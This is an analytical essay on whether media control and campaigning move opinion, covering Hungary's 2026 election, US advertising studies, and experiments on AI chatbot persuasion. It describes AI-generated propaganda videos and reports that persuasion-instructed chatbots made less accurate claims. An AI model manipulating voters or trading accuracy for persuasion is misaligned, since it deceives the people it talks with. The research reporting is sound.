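Hungary's election on April 12, 2026, was a real-world test of media control. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had won four consecutive elections, each with a two-thirds majority in parliament. Its main challenger was Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, who had belonged to Fidesz until 2024. Pro-government outlets made up more than 80 percent of the country's traditional media, according to the *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) by the Budapest research institute Political Capital and other election monitors.

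ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, measured news coverage in the last five weeks of the campaign. The table shows how three channels divided their coverage.

| Channel | Government | Fidesz | Tisza |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (public) | 43% | 22% | 29% |
| TV2 (private) | 51% | 21% | 26% |
| Hír TV (private) | 20% | 60% | 18% |

The airtime shares make the news look more balanced than it was, because these channels covered the government and Fidesz mostly in a positive or neutral tone and Tisza mostly in a negative one. A hostile report about Tisza counts toward Tisza's share but pushes viewers toward Fidesz, so people who watched only these channels received a nearly one-sided flow of messages.

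Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely's *Túlfeszített húr* (2026), a report by a Hungarian media-monitoring group, describes how public money added to this. In 2025 the government ran a "national consultation" that asked citizens leading questions about taxes it said Tisza was planning. It spent more than 8 billion forints (roughly 21 million euros) advertising the consultation in 374 newspapers, websites, and radio and television stations. Only 1.6 million people replied. That fall Indamedia, whose news site Index had published the supposed tax plan, bought the publisher of *Blikk*, a popular tabloid. Another tabloid, *Bors*, printed more than four million free copies of special issues about the taxes and the horrors of war, in a country with about eight million eligible voters.

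Fidesz also dominated online advertising until the fall of 2025. Political Capital calculates in *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* that Fidesz and its allies spent 9.2 million euros on political advertisements on Google and Meta platforms in the first nine months of that year, 87 percent of all such spending in Hungary. Both companies then stopped carrying political advertisements in the European Union. Fidesz's allies got some past the filters, but most paid political advertising disappeared.

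Overall, however, the flow of information in Hungary was lopsided rather than one-sided. ODIHR found that two private channels, RTL and ATV, were balanced and that several large news sites were neutral toward all parties or critical of them all. Magyar could speak to anyone with a Facebook account. Hungarians who wanted to hear the other side could do it much more easily than Brazilians could in 1972.

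### AI-generated videos and invented plans

Fidesz's main message was that Orbán meant peace and that a Tisza government would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. Its allies used AI to make videos of what that might look like. The one that caused the most anger shows a little girl waiting for her father, who is captured and executed in the war. Two Fidesz Facebook pages published it, and Political Capital counted 842,000 views on one and 714,000 on the other. Another video, published on Orbán's page, shows an AI-generated Magyar taking a late-night call from an AI-generated Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission.

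The posts labeled both of these as AI-generated. Others had no label, according to Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely, including one Orbán shared in which young Hungarians go to the Ukrainian front and come home in coffins. Pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "Tisza program" whose promises included extra taxes on pets.

Krekó, Demény and colleagues, in *Hungary's 2026 Election*, report a telephone survey of 1,000 adults in late March. Seventy-three percent said they had come across AI-generated or manipulated material on social media, and 90 percent considered its use in politics entirely unacceptable. Among people who had seen deepfake videos, 37 percent said one had fooled them, and 52 percent said they had been unsure whether a video was real.

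Political Capital takes the last figure as a sign that the videos probably failed. This seems hasty, because people can disapprove of a technique and still be influenced by it, as with advertising. The survey also missed exposure among people who never realized that a video was artificial, since they would have answered No. Reported exposure was highest among Tisza supporters, at 88 percent, possibly because they were the most inclined to recognize a Fidesz video as manipulation.

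The polls on the war are better evidence because they measured the belief the videos were meant to create. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. In a survey by Political Capital, 78 percent of government supporters believed that Kyiv and the West wanted to pull Hungary into the fighting, but 62 percent of the whole population rejected the idea. The videos might have slowed the fall in fear of war, but they didn't stop it.

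Ágnes Urbán, who directs Mérték, thinks Fidesz made a mistake by starting to use AI too early and too crudely, as she says in an interview in *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (Teczár, 2026). One image, which was easy to see through, showed Magyar on a leash held by a German politician. If Urbán is right, voters learned from crude examples to distrust the better ones. Either way, the campaign tested mass-produced videos on people who mostly knew which side had made them.

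### Why Fidesz lost

Tisza won 53.18 percent of the party-list vote and Fidesz 38.61 percent, according to the full count in Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Tisza took 141 of the 199 seats, Fidesz 52 and the far-right party Mi Hazánk 6. Turnout was 79.6 percent, up from 70.2 percent in 2022 and the highest since the end of communism.

Fidesz received about 3.06 million list votes in 2022 and 2.46 million in 2026, a loss of roughly a fifth, even though many more people voted in 2026. Its media had failed to hold on to some of the people it had once persuaded, and had also failed to persuade new ones. Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, is therefore only partly right to argue that Orbán kept his base and that new voters overwhelmed it.

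The economy is the most obvious explanation. Most voters saw their living standards decline from the fall of 2022, and in 2023 Hungary had the highest inflation in the European Union (Political Capital, *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime*, 2026). Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) concludes that voters cared more about prices and stagnation than about Orbán's geopolitical choices. Urbán says that forecasts based on economic data, which assumed that propaganda made little difference, performed well. Social Europe (2026) objects that stagnation, corruption and bad public services were not new, and that Fidesz had successfully blamed them on outsiders in three earlier elections. But inflation this high was new, and people encountered it whenever they shopped.

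The government also lost much of its moral authority in 2024, when it emerged that the president had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child sexual abuse. Fidesz had campaigned for years as the protector of children. Péter Krekó, the director of Political Capital, told Teczár that afterwards the government's communication seemed to have "lost its magic". The scandal's effect is hard to separate from Magyar's, because he broke with Fidesz in the same year and Tisza won 30 percent in the European election that June.

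Magyar had been a Fidesz insider, which probably made him harder to dismiss, like the critics from a president's own party in Baum and Groeling's theory. He also didn't ask conservatives to change their values. According to Ésik, he appealed to the same patriotism as Orbán and argued that Fidesz had abandoned it. In Zaller's terms, this removed the cue that had let Fidesz voters reject earlier opposition leaders as left-wing.

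Magyar used what he knew to warn supporters of smears before they appeared. Political Capital compares this to a vaccine, and experiments on warning people in advance support the idea. But nobody compared Hungarians who heard Magyar's warnings with similar people who didn't, so any estimate of the warnings' effect on the vote is a guess.

Social media may have mattered less than it seems. Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts in the two months to mid-March drew 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's, though Fidesz posted more. But a popular politician will get more reactions whether or not the posts persuade anyone. The advertising ban deprived Fidesz of its main way to turn money into attention, and Urbán thinks its importance is "hard to overestimate". The ban may have made it harder for Fidesz to recover, but it can't explain how the party fell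 behind. By June 2025, when Fidesz and its allies were still paying for almost nine tenths of the political advertising on Google and Meta, Magyar already led Orbán by 53 to 44 percent on competence as a potential prime minister, and more people expected Tisza to win than Fidesz.

Another explanation is that Fidesz misled itself. Pollsters close to the government kept reporting a Fidesz lead, and after the election one of the party's politicians admitted, "We deceived ourselves." Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely also noticed surprise in interviews on election night. But it suggests that Fidesz may have seen a real chance of losing, given the threats against critics and the purchase of *Blikk* in 2025. Self-deception would help explain why the party kept repeating its message about the war, but not why voters left.

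The economy and Magyar's candidacy seem to be the most important of these explanations. Inflation gave people a reason to want a new government, and Magyar was an alternative they could imagine voting for. However, much of the analysis, including the argument in Social Europe, comes from Political Capital, so these accounts agree partly because they share a source.

### What one election can show

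Hungary's result shows that a government with most of the traditional media, far more money and plenty of AI-generated material can still lose a competitive election. The Conversation's *Viktor Orbán's election loss shows the limits of his propaganda machine* (2026) argues more broadly that people can easily overstate the power of information control, and that attacks voters see as dishonest may damage the attacker.

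The propaganda may still have had a large effect. Its effect is the difference between the 38.6 percent that Fidesz won and what it would have won without the propaganda. After high inflation, a scandal and sixteen years in office, that might have been 35 percent or 25. Nobody knows, because every part of Hungary was exposed to the campaign before voting. Results in the rural northeast suggest a limited effect, since local radio there broadcast government messages almost without interruption and Tisza still nearly swept two counties. But these counties also differ from Budapest in income, public services and much else, so this is much weaker evidence than the comparison that Adena and colleagues could make.

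Fidesz's four earlier victories are equally weak evidence that its media control worked. It won the first, in 2010, from opposition, before it had built the system. In 2014 it took two thirds of the seats with only about 45 percent of the list vote. The electoral rules favor the largest party, and its opponents were divided for most of this time. (Those rules also helped Tisza turn 53 percent of the vote into 71 percent of the seats.)

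Krekó offers more direct evidence from 2022, when he says more than half of voters believed that an opposition government would send Hungarian men to the front, and a third believed it would make gender surgery easier for minors. These beliefs presumably came from Fidesz, since they were false and its media promoted them. It is less clear whether they changed votes, because people who had already decided to vote for Fidesz would have been more willing to believe the worst of its opponents.

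Propaganda can also provoke opposition that surveys of its audience miss. Urbán thinks that researchers, herself included, had focused on people who believed Fidesz's messages and neglected those, especially the young, who were so repelled that they became politically active. This would fit the record turnout and the negative effects in Germany. If she is right, a campaign that persuades many people can still lose votes for its side.

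### Where control of the media moved opinion

Media control seems to work best on subjects people know little about. Unity was a new party in 1999, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine was only weeks old when Hungarians voted in April 2022. Four years later, Fidesz repeated much the same message through much the same media, but by then voters had lived through four years of war next door without Hungary joining in, and had formed an opinion of Magyar. This comparison within one country is stronger evidence than the comparisons between countries, although the economy had also changed.

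The effect of one-sided messages also depends on whether people can check the claims for themselves. Few Hungarians could find out what officials in Brussels were planning, but all of them could see what food cost. No broadcaster controlled people's experience of economic growth in Brazil, which helped the government's message, or of inflation in Hungary, which undermined it.

A single opposing source can make a large difference if people pay attention to it. NTV reduced Unity's vote share by almost 9 percentage points, while uncensored internet access by itself did very little in Beijing because students didn't use it to read the news. In Hungary, people already used Facebook, but before 2024 many who disliked Fidesz thought another Orbán victory was inevitable. Magyar gave people a reason to listen. A government that wants to keep its advantage may therefore only need to make the alternatives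 seem dull or hopeless, which is easier than blocking all of them.

Media control may also become less persuasive the longer a party governs. When Germans voted in March 1933, the Nazis had run the radio for five weeks and could still blame their predecessors for unemployment. By 2026, Fidesz had governed Hungary for sixteen years, promising security and competence throughout. It could still reach most Hungarians, but they could compare its messages with years of their own experience.

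## Whether evenly matched campaigns cancel out

Hungary's government lost even though it dominated the media. In most democratic campaigns neither side dominates, so rival messages have the best chance of offsetting each other.

### The equilibrium claim

Zaller's 1996 essay, *The Myth of Massive Media Impact Revived*, makes the boldest case that opposing campaigns cancel out. As Mutz presents the argument, the two sides must match in skill as well as in how much they say. Mutz also points out that soap companies rarely have the problem of campaigns canceling out. Candidates advertise at the same time because they share an election day, but Dial and Dove seldom start campaigns simultaneously, so either company can watch what happens to its sales.

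Economists would call this an equilibrium if neither candidate could do better by changing only their own spending. A candidate who cut back would lose votes, and one who spent more would gain votes worth less than the extra money. Both could then spend enormous amounts with no net effect.

Iyengar and Simon conclude that persuasion should be visible only when one candidate has a significant advantage in resources or skill. Presidential candidates rarely have such an advantage. In 2024, for instance, Kamala Harris had a great deal of money, but the two sides still ran nearly the same amount of broadcast advertising. If Iyengar and Simon are right, researchers have spent decades focusing mostly on presidential campaigns, where they were least likely to detect persuasion.

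In *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, Gelman and King (1993) set out to explain why polls swing wildly during a presidential campaign even though political scientists can predict the result months ahead. Their *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections* gives the example of Michael Dukakis, who led George H. W. Bush by 17 points at one stage in 1988 and lost by 8. A forecasting model built on economic and political conditions missed the national vote that year by 0.2 percentage points, while polls taken when the forecast came out missed it by 2.8 on average.

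They think such forecasts work partly because the campaigns are balanced. Their forecasts would probably fail if one presidential campaign were much stronger than the other, but they knew of no modern case that would test this. They note that money does influence uneven congressional races and ballot measures.

But balance alone doesn't explain why the polls moved by 25 points. Gelman and King argue that voters gradually learn where the candidates stand and settle on "enlightened preferences". Johnston and Lachance describe Gelman and King's 1993 article as the charter statement for current thinking about campaigns, and quote its remark that the relevant question is why the polls "begin where they do".

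If two campaigns merely cancel, an election without either would have had the same result, but if they teach voters which candidate suits them, an election without them might have gone to Dukakis. Two balanced campaigns could then have a large net effect, even though neither gained an advantage over the other and a forecaster could predict the result. Voters might also have learned enough from the news without any campaigning. Both accounts predict trouble for a candidate who falls silent, since voters would then learn only what the opponent wanted them to know.

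### Two models of competing campaigns

Two simple models can show how canceling might arise and what it would hide. They are illustrations, and the numbers in them are invented.

Two campaigns compete over a single opinion. Each would pay *V* dollars to move it one percentage point. One unit of effort, such as one showing of an advertisement, costs the first campaign *c* and the second *k*. The first campaign buys *x* units and the second *y*.

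In the additive model, the first side's effort moves opinion toward it by *b*·ln(1 + *x*) points, and the rival's effort moves it back by *b*·ln(1 + *y*). Here ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra unit less effective than the one before, and *b* reflects how easily people change their minds. The first side's gain after costs is

*V*·*b*·ln(1 + *x*) − *c*·*x*

It keeps buying until one more unit is worth only what it costs, which happens when *Vb*/(1 + *x*) = *c*. So 1 + *x* = *bV*/*c*, and by the same reasoning 1 + *y* = *bV*/*k*. (This assumes that *bV* is larger than either side's unit cost. Otherwise that side buys nothing.) Subtracting the rival's effect from the first side's gives

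net shift = *b*·ln(*bV*/*c*) − *b*·ln(*bV*/*k*) = *b*·ln(*k*/*c*)

With equal costs, this is zero. If the rival is absent, the shift is the whole of *b*·ln(*bV*/*c*).

Suppose *b* is 2, a point of opinion is worth $5 million to each side, and each side pays $10,000 per showing. Each side buys 999 showings for just under $10 million and moves opinion 13.8 points in its own favor, so the net shift is zero. If one side dropped out, the other would shift opinion by 13.8 points.

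If the first side's cost falls to $1,000 per showing, perhaps because it has better AI, it can buy 9,999 showings for about the same money as before, and its own effect grows to 18.4 points. The rival still moves opinion back by 13.8 points, so the net shift is 4.6 points, or 2.3*b*. In this model, a tenfold cost advantage helps, but the first side moves opinion only a quarter as far as it could with no rival.

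The ratio model instead assumes that opinion follows each side's proportion of the messages, as Enns argues. The first side's support is 100·*x*/(*x* + *y*) percent. Each side again buys until one more unit is worth only its cost:

- first side: 100·*V*·*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c*
- second side: 100·*V*·*x*/(*x* + *y*)² = *k*

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *x*/*y* = *k*/*c*, so the first side's share of opinion is *k*/(*k* + *c*). Equal costs produce an even split. If one side's cost is a tenth of the other's, its share is 10/11, or about 91 percent.

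In both models, evenly matched campaigns cancel out, so studying only balanced campaigns can't show which model is more accurate. The models differ when one side has a tenfold advantage, which moves opinion by 4.6 points in one example and by 41 in the other.

Equal spending doesn't show that the messages are balanced either. In the ratio model, both sides always spend the same amount, whatever their costs, because the side with cheaper messages sends more of them. In the additive example, the two budgets differ by less than $100,000 when one side sends ten times as many messages as the other.

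In both models, the marginal effect of the cheaper side's last message is *c*/*V*, or 0.002 points at $10,000 per showing. It doesn't depend on how persuadable people are. If *b* were 0.1 instead of 2, each side would stop after 49 showings and its total effect would be only 0.4 points, but the last showing would still add 0.002. Someone who measured only the last showing's effect could not tell whether the total effect of a side's advertising was 0.4 points or 13.8. When the cheaper side gains its advantage and starts to move opinion, the marginal effect falls to 0.0002 points.

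Campaigns should buy far more showings of their advertisements when the public is more persuadable, so the amount they spend would indicate how persuadable it is. But this holds only if campaigns know roughly what their advertisements achieve, which Mutz doubts. The models also leave out party loyalty, forgetting and everything people learn from the news.

### Places where one side advertised more

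The obvious test is whether candidates do better where they advertise more than their opponents. A simple comparison overstates the effect of advertising, because campaigns tend to buy it where they already expect to do well.

Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, avoid this problem by using the borders between television markets. Fayette and Shelby are neighboring rural counties in Illinois, each with about 22,000 people and similar incomes. Fayette receives its local stations from St. Louis, which also serves voters in Missouri, a competitive state in the 2008 presidential election. In the sixty days before that election, St. Louis stations showed thousands of presidential advertisements, while stations in Shelby's market showed fewer than twenty. Border counties contain only about 5 percent of a typical market's population, so campaigns have little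 reason to consider them when buying advertisements.

Spenkuch and Toniatti compared thousands of such neighbors across the 2004, 2008 and 2012 elections and used audience data to estimate how many advertisements people saw. When the average adult saw 21 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin improved by about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Total advertising had almost no effect on turnout.

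They also measured each candidate's votes as a share of all adults, so that one candidate's gain would not automatically appear as the other's loss. Some estimates were imprecise, but overall, a candidate's advertising raised that candidate's support and lowered the opponent's. This is fairly direct evidence that rival advertisements offset each other, but it doesn't show that either side's effect was very large.

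The political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw extended the comparison to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. They counted how many more times one party's advertisements aired than the other's in the last two months of the campaign. In a simple comparison of presidential races, a party received 0.16 points more of the vote for every 100 extra airings. When they compared neighboring counties over time, the difference fell to about 0.02 points, so most of the apparent effect came from where campaigns chose to advertise.

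The table gives their estimates for each office. The last column shows the effect of moving from an exceptionally large disadvantage to an exceptionally large advantage, compared with what is normal in neighboring counties.

| Office | Gain in vote share from 100 extra airings | Gain from a very large swing in advantage |
|---|---|---|
| President | about 0.02 points | 0.5 points |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1.0 |
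| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1.35 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 1.5 |

Each ad airing shifts the result far more in a race for state treasurer than in a presidential race, but far fewer ads air in treasurer races. Even a very large swing in advertising advantage therefore moves the result by no more than about 1.6 points for any office, though that can decide a close race. A $10 million advantage in one state might gain a presidential candidate 27,000 votes, more than the winning margin in several states in 2016.

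At that rate, an extra vote costs about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. If campaigns behaved as the models assume, these prices would measure what the last vote was worth to them, but not how many votes the rest of the advertising had won.

It is less clear that the advertising changed anyone's mind. Spenkuch and Toniatti studied the voting records of registered partisans living near market borders. Where people saw ten more advertisements for the Democrat than for the Republican, turnout among registered Democrats rose by around 0.8 percentage points relative to registered Republicans. They think this could account for much of the effect on votes. Sides and colleagues found no such difference in turnout when they compared border counties, and advertising for one office did not consistently help the party's candidates for other offices.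 It should have helped them if it were bringing more of the party's supporters to the polls.

The difference between offices seems to favor Sides and colleagues. A Democrat who turns out because of a presidential advertisement will usually vote for the party's other candidates too, so turnout alone doesn't explain why advertisements for unfamiliar offices work better. Both could be right about presidential races, though. Voters already have firm opinions of presidential candidates, so advertising may mainly affect whether supporters vote.

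These results concern a few dozen thirty-second advertisements, and a whole television channel seems to have a larger effect. Researchers sometimes compare such effects using the persuasion rate, the percentage of people who change their behavior after receiving a message. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate a rate of 0.01 to 1.1 percent for presidential advertising. They cite earlier estimates of 11.6 percent for the arrival of Fox News on local cable systems and 7.7 percent for NTV in Russia.

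### Randomized advertising and campaign contact

An experiment on the 1994 race for governor of California appears to strongly support the equilibrium claim. Iyengar and Simon report that Kathleen Brown, the Democrat, led by 12 points among participants who saw no advertisements. Pete Wilson, the Republican governor, led by 13 among those who saw only his advertisement about crime. The candidates were tied when Brown answered with an advertisement about the economy, but Wilson led by 12 when she answered with one about crime.

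One unanswered advertisement moved the margin by 25 points, and a good reply offset about half of that. But a reply on Wilson's best issue offset almost nothing, so equal volume wasn't enough to cancel his message. Effects this large seem unlikely outside the laboratory, because laboratory participants gave their opinions soon after watching the advertisement. If every showing had this much effect, the large advertising advantages in the table would have produced landslides.

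Early in 2006, Texas Governor Rick Perry's reelection campaign let the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly choose when its advertisements would start in 18 television markets and how heavily they would run. Pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. At the heaviest volume, enough for the average viewer to see an advertisement about ten times in a week, Perry's support rose by roughly 5 percentage points that week. The effect had nearly disappeared within one or two weeks.

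Such a large effect is consistent with the idea that messages work well when nobody answers them. The election was still ten months away, and Texans were hearing little other campaigning. But the experiment didn't compare this period with one when Perry's opponents were also advertising, so it can't show how much a reply would have reduced the effect.

Experiments closer to general elections have mostly found much smaller effects. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Most tested visits, telephone calls or mail. Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. They found effects in two unusual situations. In the first, a candidate held an especially unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would mind. In the second, campaigns contacted people long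 before the election and researchers measured the effects immediately, but these effects faded before anyone voted.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign while it was under way. In 59 experiments, about 34,000 people watched either campaign advertisements or an unrelated commercial. Seeing an advertisement changed ratings of the candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in competitive and uncompetitive states, and early and late in the year, so the small average did not result from large effects on different groups canceling out.

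Two trials during the 2020 election tested longer exposure. In one, Minali Aggarwal and colleagues studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump that ran for eight months in five competitive states. The campaign randomly excluded some of the 2 million voters in the experiment. It had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned toward Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned toward Trump, though the decrease could easily be due to chance. The researchers could see who voted but not for whom, so they could not tell whether the campaign changed anyone's choice of candidate.

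Hunt Allcott and colleagues instead removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the election, in a study of more than 60,000 people. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, knowledge or how people felt about the candidates.

Canceling doesn't easily explain this result, even though the users lost both sides' advertisements at once. The presidential campaigns had mostly aimed at their own supporters, so a typical Democrat lost mainly Democratic advertisements and a typical Republican mainly Republican ones. Yet the researchers found no effect when they looked at each party separately.

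### Why experiments should reveal effects that cancel

The near-zero results are a serious problem for the equilibrium claim. Suppose a campaign sends canvassers to a randomly chosen half of 10,000 voters. The opponent doesn't know which voters the canvassers visited, so it doesn't send them a matching reply. Both halves see the same television advertisements from both sides, and the opponent's other messages also affect them equally. If the visits win over 5 percent of the people who receive them, the two halves will differ by 5 points, however much the parties compete elsewhere.

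Offsetting alone therefore can't explain a result near zero. Anyone who still believes in large hidden effects has to explain why the added message did so little. People may have heard so many similar messages that another made no difference, or known too much about the candidates before the campaign began. The message may also have worked, but its effect faded before anyone measured it.

These explanations have different consequences for a side that stops advertising. If people are saturated with messages, the earliest ones may have had most of the effect, and a silent side would lose a great deal. If people rely on what they learned years ago, staying silent for one campaign should do little damage. If effects fade quickly, silence matters mostly in the last week or two of the campaign.

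### Saturation

In the additive model, the total effect can be huge and the marginal effect tiny because the effect saturates. The first showing adds 1.4 points, and the last of 999 adds 0.002. If real advertising worked this way, an extra advertisement should have a much larger effect in places that have seen few.

Spenkuch and Toniatti found that presidential advertising was about equally effective in competitive and uncompetitive states, although some people in their data saw more than 450 ads and others saw virtually none. Sides and colleagues found that the gains from advertising shrank only at very high volumes, and even then more advertising almost always brought more votes. The results of Coppock and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this.

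The timing of effects fits saturation somewhat better than cancellation. The large effect in Texas and the early effects that Kalla and Broockman found both came before voters had heard much from the campaigns. But opinions also tend to be less firm early in a campaign, and that alone could make them easier to move.

Comparing states also tests only whether people are saturated with advertisements. Somebody in an uncompetitive state may see no presidential advertisements but still hear about the candidates every day on the news, and so could be saturated with messages in general. Even so, advertising itself doesn't seem to have the sharply diminishing returns needed to hide a very large effect.

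### Prior knowledge

What people already know produces the inertial resistance that Zaller described. In the weighted average that Bartels used, the weight of a new message depends on how much information lies behind the earlier opinion:

weight of the new message = new information / (earlier information + new information)

Suppose a message pulls someone's rating of a candidate toward a value 50 points away. If the message carries 1 unit of information and the person already has 4, its weight is 1/5 and the rating moves by 10 points. If the person already has 99, the rating moves by half a point.

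In surveys that Sides and colleagues used, almost everyone could rate the presidential candidates, but 20 to 40 percent could not rate House or Senate candidates. Nearly half could not say how liberal or conservative the House candidates were. Advertising also reduced these "don't know" answers more in congressional races than in presidential ones.

Party loyalty could explain why Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns persuade people more easily in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label. It is a less convincing explanation for why advertisements have a much larger effect in races for state treasurer than in presidential races. Candidates for both offices usually have a party label next to their names, but voters have much less information about candidates for treasurer.

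Experiments that Broockman and Kalla ran during the 2020 presidential campaign also support this. Messages about Biden affected voting intentions more than messages about Trump, whom people already knew more about. The two candidates were running in the same election, so differences between offices can't explain the result. Voters are rarely as familiar with mayors as with presidents. In an Italian city, a mayor's campaign sent randomized messages about his competence, which Spenkuch and Toniatti say increased his support by about 4.1 points.

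Texas fits this pattern less well, because Perry had been governor for five years when his advertisements raised his support by 5 points. Voters presumably had an opinion of him already, but they may not have been thinking about the election, and an advertisement could remind them of reasons to support him. That would also explain why the effect disappeared so quickly.

Prior knowledge seems to best explain the small effects in presidential races. But it only partly defends the equilibrium claim, because voters with 99 units of earlier information wouldn't produce a landslide against a candidate for staying quiet one fall.

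### Decay

Fading effects would limit how much a campaign can build up over time. Suppose each week of advertising adds 5 points and four fifths of the effect disappears by the following week. A campaign that runs indefinitely levels off at

5 + 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.2² + … = 5/(1 − 0.2) = 6.25 points

A year of advertising achieves hardly more than a month of it does. If the campaign then stops, 1.25 points remain after one week and 0.25 after two. If only a tenth of the effect disappeared each week, the same advertising would build toward 50 points, although the campaign would surely run out of people to persuade first.

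Real decay seems to be closer to the fast case, with some exceptions. Hill, Lo, Vavreck and Zaller studied advertising in the 2000 presidential election and in the 2006 races for Congress and governor. Most of the effect disappeared quickly, but in the presidential race some of it lasted at least six weeks. The immediate effects were larger in the 2006 races and faded more completely. Zaller's later work therefore makes it harder to believe that large effects build up unnoticed over a long campaign.

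Decay may also explain part of the gap between Texas and presidential elections. Seeing an advertisement ten times raised Perry's support by about 5 points, or half a point per viewing. In Spenkuch and Toniatti's data, 21 extra viewings over sixty days raised support by about 0.6 points, or 0.03 per viewing. If the extra viewings were spread evenly and only those in the last week still had an effect on election day, two or three of them produced the whole gain, each adding about 0.2 points. That is still less than in Texas, but much closer.

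This calculation is crude, since campaigns advertise more heavily at the end and Texans told an interviewer their preference rather than casting a vote. Forgetting also can't explain everything, because the effects were already small when Coppock and colleagues asked people for their opinions shortly after they had watched the advertisements.

How small these effects are depends on the comparison. A gain of 0.7 points from a single advertisement would be remarkable if thirty advertisements produced thirty times as much, but county results suggest that they produce far less. Outside an experiment, some people leave the room or look at their phones, and those who do watch soon forget much of what they saw.

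If effects fade within weeks, a side with less money can let its opponent dominate summer advertising and save its own ads for the end, because it loses more if it has to stay quiet just before people vote. Campaigns still advertise months ahead, and Spenkuch and Toniatti suggest that they may be right to, because effects on who turns out could outlast effects on opinion.

### What one side would lose by falling silent

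Presidential candidates don't stop advertising everywhere, so nobody has observed the total effect directly, but Spenkuch and Toniatti's figures allow a rough estimate. The average county in their data recorded 71 ad viewings per adult in the last sixty days, or about 35 for each side if the split was even. If every 21 viewings shift the margin by 0.5 to 0.7 points, a candidate who stopped advertising would lose about 1 point of the margin. In places with more than 450 viewings, the loss would be 5 to 7 points.

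These figures assume that every advertisement works equally well. If the first few work best, as in the additive model, the same data imply a loss of nearly 4 points in the average county. The evidence on saturation makes the lower figure more likely. Either loss would have decided some recent presidential elections, but neither would be a landslide, and the candidate would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

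A candidate who doesn't advertise would probably lose more support per missing advertisement in a race between unknown candidates. In any race, the loss could also be larger if the candidate were silent outside advertising too. Candidates who run no advertisements still appear on the news and in debates, and still have a party whose supporters know how to vote. The experiments and border comparisons hold all of this constant, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the public hears nothing at all from one side.

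No experiment has lasted long enough to measure what a party would lose by not campaigning for years. Voters resist a presidential campaign largely because of what they already know, and they learned much of that from earlier campaigns by the same parties. Two parties could have small effects on each other's support this year because both have been campaigning for decades. If one stopped for ten years, new voters would grow up without its arguments and older ones would gradually forget them.

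## How strongly AI persuades, how many it reaches and for how long

The experiments on campaigning mostly tested short advertisements, mail, telephone calls and visits. An AI chatbot can instead spend a quarter of an hour answering one person's objections, and can do so with many people at once. How far this could move a whole public depends on three quantities:

average shift = effect per conversation × reach × retention

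The effect is how much a conversation with an AI shifts people's opinions, measured right afterward. Reach is the share of the public that has such a conversation, and retention is the share of the effect that remains at a later date. Researchers have measured the effect far more often than reach or retention.

### The effect of one conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected nearly 77,000 responses from British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The effect is the difference, in points on that scale, between their final ratings and those of a control group. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it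 had written, or roughly 10 points compared with 7.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because of their later training, though they were about the same size. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry about AI, added less than half a point on average.

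The most effective instruction, to give plenty of facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points. The instruction often made models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 percent of its claims under this instruction and 78 percent under others. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the best combination of model, training and instructions, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first.

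This fits the airport example fairly well, since the man's answer depended on how many reasons he had accepted for each side. In Chong and Druckman's experiments, a frame's strength mattered more than how often people read it, but a chatbot that makes twenty different claims isn't repeating a single frame.

Opinions of famous candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland the following year, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

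The larger American effect is about four times that of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but still small compared with the effects on policy opinions. Americans had known Trump as a candidate for nine years, which may be why arguments for him had less effect than arguments for Harris. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

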